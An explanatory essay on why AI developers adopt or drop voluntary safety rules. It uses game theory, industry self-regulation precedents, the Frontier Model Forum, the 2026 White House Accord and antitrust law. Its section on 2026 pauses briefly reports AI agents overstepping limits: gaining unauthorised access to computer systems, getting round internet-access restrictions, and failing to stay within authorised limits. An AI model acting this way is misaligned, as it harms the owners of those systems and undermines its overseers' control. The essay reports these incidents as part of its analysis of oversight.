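Developers often adopt safety rules voluntarily and sometimes abandon them, and their decisions depend largely on what they expect their rivals to do. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six outside researchers company laptops, office space and access to its internal tools, although no law required this and no international body can make a developer accept inspectors. Eight months earlier, the company had dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind.

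### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to hold back new models until outsiders have tested them. If both adopt the rule, the public trusts AI more and each gains 4. If only one adopts it, that firm loses sales while it waits and gains 1, and its rival gains 3. If neither adopts it, each gains 2.

| One firm's gain | If its rival adopts | If its rival holds out |
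|---|---|---|
| It adopts | 4 | 1 |
| It holds out | 3 | 2 |

Each firm wants to do whatever the other does. If a firm thinks its rival will adopt with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from adopting and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from holding out. Adopting is better only if *p* is above one half. Two pairs of firms with identical payoffs could therefore reach opposite results only because one pair is more trusting. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

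Adoption is harder with more firms. Suppose there are six, and one holdout is enough to spoil the benefit for the rest. Each firm will adopt only if it thinks it more likely than not that all five others will too. If it treats their decisions as independent, it needs to be about 87% sure of each.

Now suppose a lone holdout gains 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first company to release a much better model wins most of the customers. Holding out then beats adopting by 5 to 4 if the rival adopts, and by 2 to 1 if it doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm holds out regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

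Nobody knows which game frontier developers are playing, and it probably differs between rules. Developers give up little by publishing a safety framework, so that looks more like a stag hunt, while a long pause in training looks more like a prisoner's dilemma.

### What a common forum can change

A forum where developers meet can change what they believe about each other, which may be enough to get them to adopt a rule in a stag hunt. But a promise made there is weak evidence that a firm will adopt. Even a firm that plans to hold out gains 3 instead of 2 if its rival adopts, so it would promise to adopt whatever it planned to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990. A promise is easier to believe if somebody can check it.

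In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by refusing a safety rule even when it is certain its rival will adopt it, so trust alone isn't enough. A penalty of more than 1 unit of payoff would make adoption the better choice if holdouts were always caught, but it would have to exceed 4 if they had only a 25% chance of being caught.

Repeated dealings can replace a formal penalty. Suppose each firm follows the rule until the other breaks it, then never follows it again. A firm that breaks the rule gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so keeping it is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one third. If the rival takes an extra round to notice, that minimum chance rises to about 58%. Monitoring therefore matters even when nobody can impose a fine. AI might be unusual, because a developer that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead may not care about later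 rounds.

A forum has much less influence over what a company gains by refusing to adopt a rule, which depends on customers and investors. It also has no power over companies that never join, and members who dislike a penalty can leave.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member firms fund the organisation through fees, their representatives sit on its board, and it does not lobby. Applicants need to show that they can build or deploy frontier models and that they have a record of attention to safety.

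Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports published by July 2026, on subjects such as biological risk, security for AI agents and outside assessment. The Forum also manages a research fund of more than $10 million, which its four founders and several philanthropists set up.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks by May 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum released its first brief on what a framework should contain that November. The Forum therefore probably did more to refine the idea and spread it among members than to start it, although its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) credits it with a key role in pioneering the frameworks.

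In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information privately. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: flaws in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Sharing is useful because one developer's discovery can protect the others, but none of the categories covers whether members keep their own safety rules. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum has announced no inspections or fines. In terms of the game, the agreement can improve beliefs, but it does little to monitor compliance, and the Forum has no obvious penalty short of ending a firm's membership.

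Rivals can also monitor each other. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but reported worrying behaviour in two other OpenAI models, especially when users tried to misuse them. The tested models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release, and both companies released newer models after the tests.

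### Promises made to governments

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and the number later rose to 16. They promised, among other things, to have models tested before release, to protect model weights and to report publicly on what their models could do, but nobody was responsible for checking that they did so.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored all 16 companies using public evidence, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average company earned just over half of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. A company may have scored low because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did, and companies have some reason to keep security measures private.

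The commitments companies signed in Seoul in 2024 were more demanding on paper. Each company promised to publish a framework by February 2025 defining the level at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep risks below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR counted twelve with published policies in 2025. That is a decent result for a voluntary promise with a deadline, but it shows only how many companies published a policy.

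The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 came after the summer's security breaches. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, under which each company promised to:

- monitor what its models can do and whether they break into other systems;
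- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it too;
- give a committee of independent board members oversight of all the results.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It also doesn't specify what auditors must test. Each company picks its own auditor, so it can choose a friendly one.

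Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* mentions some lawyers' argument that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the commitment by punishing a company for breaking a public promise. This could work against a company that hired no auditor, but it would be much harder to use against one that hired a weak auditor, because the commitment's wording is so general. The current commission also seems unlikely to try, since Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

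CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee by then. These dates are easy to check, so a company that misses one will at least face questions, but the quality of the audits will be much harder to judge.

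The Accord also doesn't cover the same companies as the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A firm deciding whether to trust its rivals therefore has to keep track of several sets of promises.

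Two other voluntary arrangements are even harder to assess. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders couldn't check compliance. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

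### What nuclear plants and chemical firms did

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves for much longer. The most encouraging case is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's account of how it worked, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the owners' belief that another serious accident at any plant could shut down every plant.

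INPO's teams visited each plant every year or two, compared it with the best plants in the industry and gave it a grade. The grades were confidential, but the institute's president revealed them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant was embarrassed in front of his peers. The industry's mutual insurer also required INPO membership for coverage.

INPO's power still depended partly on the federal regulator. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the owner's board, and senior executives soon left.

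Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical American nuclear plant in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. INPO can't be credited with the whole decline, because federal rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Both INPO and the regulator missed severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio until workers found it in 2002.

The American chemical industry had a similar shock in 1984, when a gas leak at an American-owned plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required members to accept codes on pollution, safety and dealing with the public. But for years the association did not send inspectors or expel firms that ignored the codes.

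In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme, with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They found no evidence that membership sped up environmental improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. One likely reason is that heavy polluters joined to improve their reputations. In a 2013 study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for differences between firms that joined and those that didn't. They still found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members.

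The same two researchers found that Responsible Care cut industrial accidents by roughly two-thirds. If both results are right, the programme reduced failures that hurt the firms themselves but not those that mostly harmed their neighbours. AI developers may likewise be more careful about data leaks than about catastrophic risks.

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical firms in the 1990s | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
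|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspected | INPO's own teams | Nobody outside the firm had to | Evaluators that each developer chooses |
| Cost of a bad result | Embarrassment before peers, trouble with the insurer, a possible shutdown | Little | Bad publicity, and perhaps action by a state or the EU |
| Competition among members | Weak, as most had local monopolies | Strong | Very strong |
| Effect of one firm's accident on the rest | Potentially ruinous | Damaging | Probably damaging |

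Inspections, and consequences for failing them, explain much of the difference between the nuclear industry's INPO and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Competition matters too, because a utility with a local monopoly lost few customers by spending more on safety. It had little to gain by refusing to cooperate, so INPO was probably solving a stag hunt, in which each member prefers to cooperate if the others do. An accident at one AI developer can hurt the others, as in the nuclear industry, but AI developers also compete as chemical companies do, which makes INPO harder for them to copy.

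### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training of more capable models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. Anthropic hoped other developers would adopt similar rules, and many published frameworks, though often without as clear a promise to pause.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. In the game, the pledge had committed Anthropic to adopting the rule even if its payoff was 1 while its rival got 3 or 5. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had already moved in this direction in 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

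Anthropic's reasoning is defensible, because a lone pause might make the world no safer if less careful companies took the lead. But if every developer reasons this way, none will pause. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks a company can't control. No one had the authority to object to it.

The new policy relies more on published risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on AI automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, a survey of staff who used the model was too small, and its questions too coarse, to reveal much about the overall risk. Outside scrutiny can therefore find real weaknesses, although Anthropic was free to ignore this review.

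### Pauses after the summer's incidents

Developers paused some work in 2026, but only after their own models had caused trouble. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face breach, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September another of its agents got round restrictions on internet access, and the company announced a wider pause on training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to the Wall Street Journal.

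Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests after three of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that the company had resumed the tests by 31 August with new controls.

These pauses are better evidence of caution than a written promise would be, because delaying a product costs money. However, a company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has strong selfish reasons to stop, including the risk of lawsuits. The pauses are weaker evidence that a developer would stop to prevent a harm that hadn't yet happened, especially if its rivals carried on.

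### Letting evaluators in

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what other developers did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match that commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access".

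Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, drew criticism because the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and that a group of evaluators had signed an open letter against such commercial ties. METR is a more convincing choice because it does not accept payment for its company reviews, though developers give it free use of their models.

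OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November. Their terms are narrower than those Anthropic gave METR, which are described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | A set topic for each, such as one large training run for METR |
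| Talking to staff | Staff may share what they would tell a colleague, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Apollo has to involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who lack prior approval |
| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can remove a few defined kinds of information, and METR can say whether it agrees | Apollo can publish, but can't use what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
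| Length | No end date announced | Four months for Apollo, about six weeks for Transluce's first assessment |

None of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages, the researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi thinks the terms of the assessments plausibly satisfy the White House Accord but not Altman's promise. He adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what a rival would most want to know.

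OpenAI had also fired three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, whichever account is right.

Even generous access has limits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team investigating the Hugging Face breach spent six days on site and had so much material that it relied heavily on AI agents to read it. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. In the game,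 these limits lower the chance of catching a holdout.

### Rivals, laws, incidents and forums

The order of events gives some idea of why developers changed their rules, though it can't prove the cause.

| Change | What came before it | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Developers publish frameworks, 2023–25 | Anthropic's example and the Seoul deadline | A rival, then a forum |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | Strong competition and no matching pledges | Rivals |
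| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some work, July–September 2026 | Intrusions by their own models | Incidents |
| Anthropic promises to admit evaluators, September 2026 | The incidents, and researchers leaving over safety | Incidents |
| OpenAI promises the same | Anthropic's pledge that day | A rival |
| Six companies sign the Accord, September 2026 | The incidents and a White House invitation | Incidents, then a forum |
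| OpenAI names four assessors, November 2026 | Altman's pledge and the Accord | A rival and a forum |

Competition pushed developers both to drop safety rules and to adopt them. It helped to end Anthropic's promise to pause, but when Anthropic pledged seven months later to admit evaluators, OpenAI made a matching pledge within a day. The difference fits the game fairly well, since a developer gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by pausing. OpenAI's version was thinner, which is also what a firm might offer if it wanted credit for matching its rival while giving up less.

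No law directly caused any of these changes, but laws affect whether a promise lasts. Under SB 53, California can fine large developers that break their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason both to keep their promises and to make vaguer ones. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect, although competition is the simpler explanation.

State attorneys general can also make a company's promises more binding. They secured safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured in 2025, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these cover the kind of decisions that led to the Hugging Face breach. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested the claims yet.

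### Antitrust limits on a joint pause

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree on a long pause together, even though that is the obvious solution if a pause is a prisoner's dilemma. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. A court could see a joint promise to delay new models as such an agreement.

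A safety motive is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society that barred engineers from competing on price because, it said, cheap engineering was dangerous. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was bad for safety.

Past cases support this suspicion. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, even though they had the technology. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers can likewise use a forum for setting minimum safety standards to agree not to exceed them.

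Much cooperation between developers carries less antitrust risk. Federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to be a problem, and the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange is similar. Developers can also write common testing standards, particularly if the process is open and each firm decides for itself whether to use them. A company may also pause alone or, as OpenAI did, copy a rival's public pledge, because matching a competitor without an agreement is generally legal. Announcing that it will pause if its rivals do is riskier, since regulators might treat the announcement as an invitation to collude.

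Developers may jointly ask Congress to impose a pause, because antitrust law protects lobbying even when competitors do it together. They can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan before they carry it out. An informal assurance from the department would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors, but only if they follow its procedures. A president's signature alone does not give the White House Accord the same effect.
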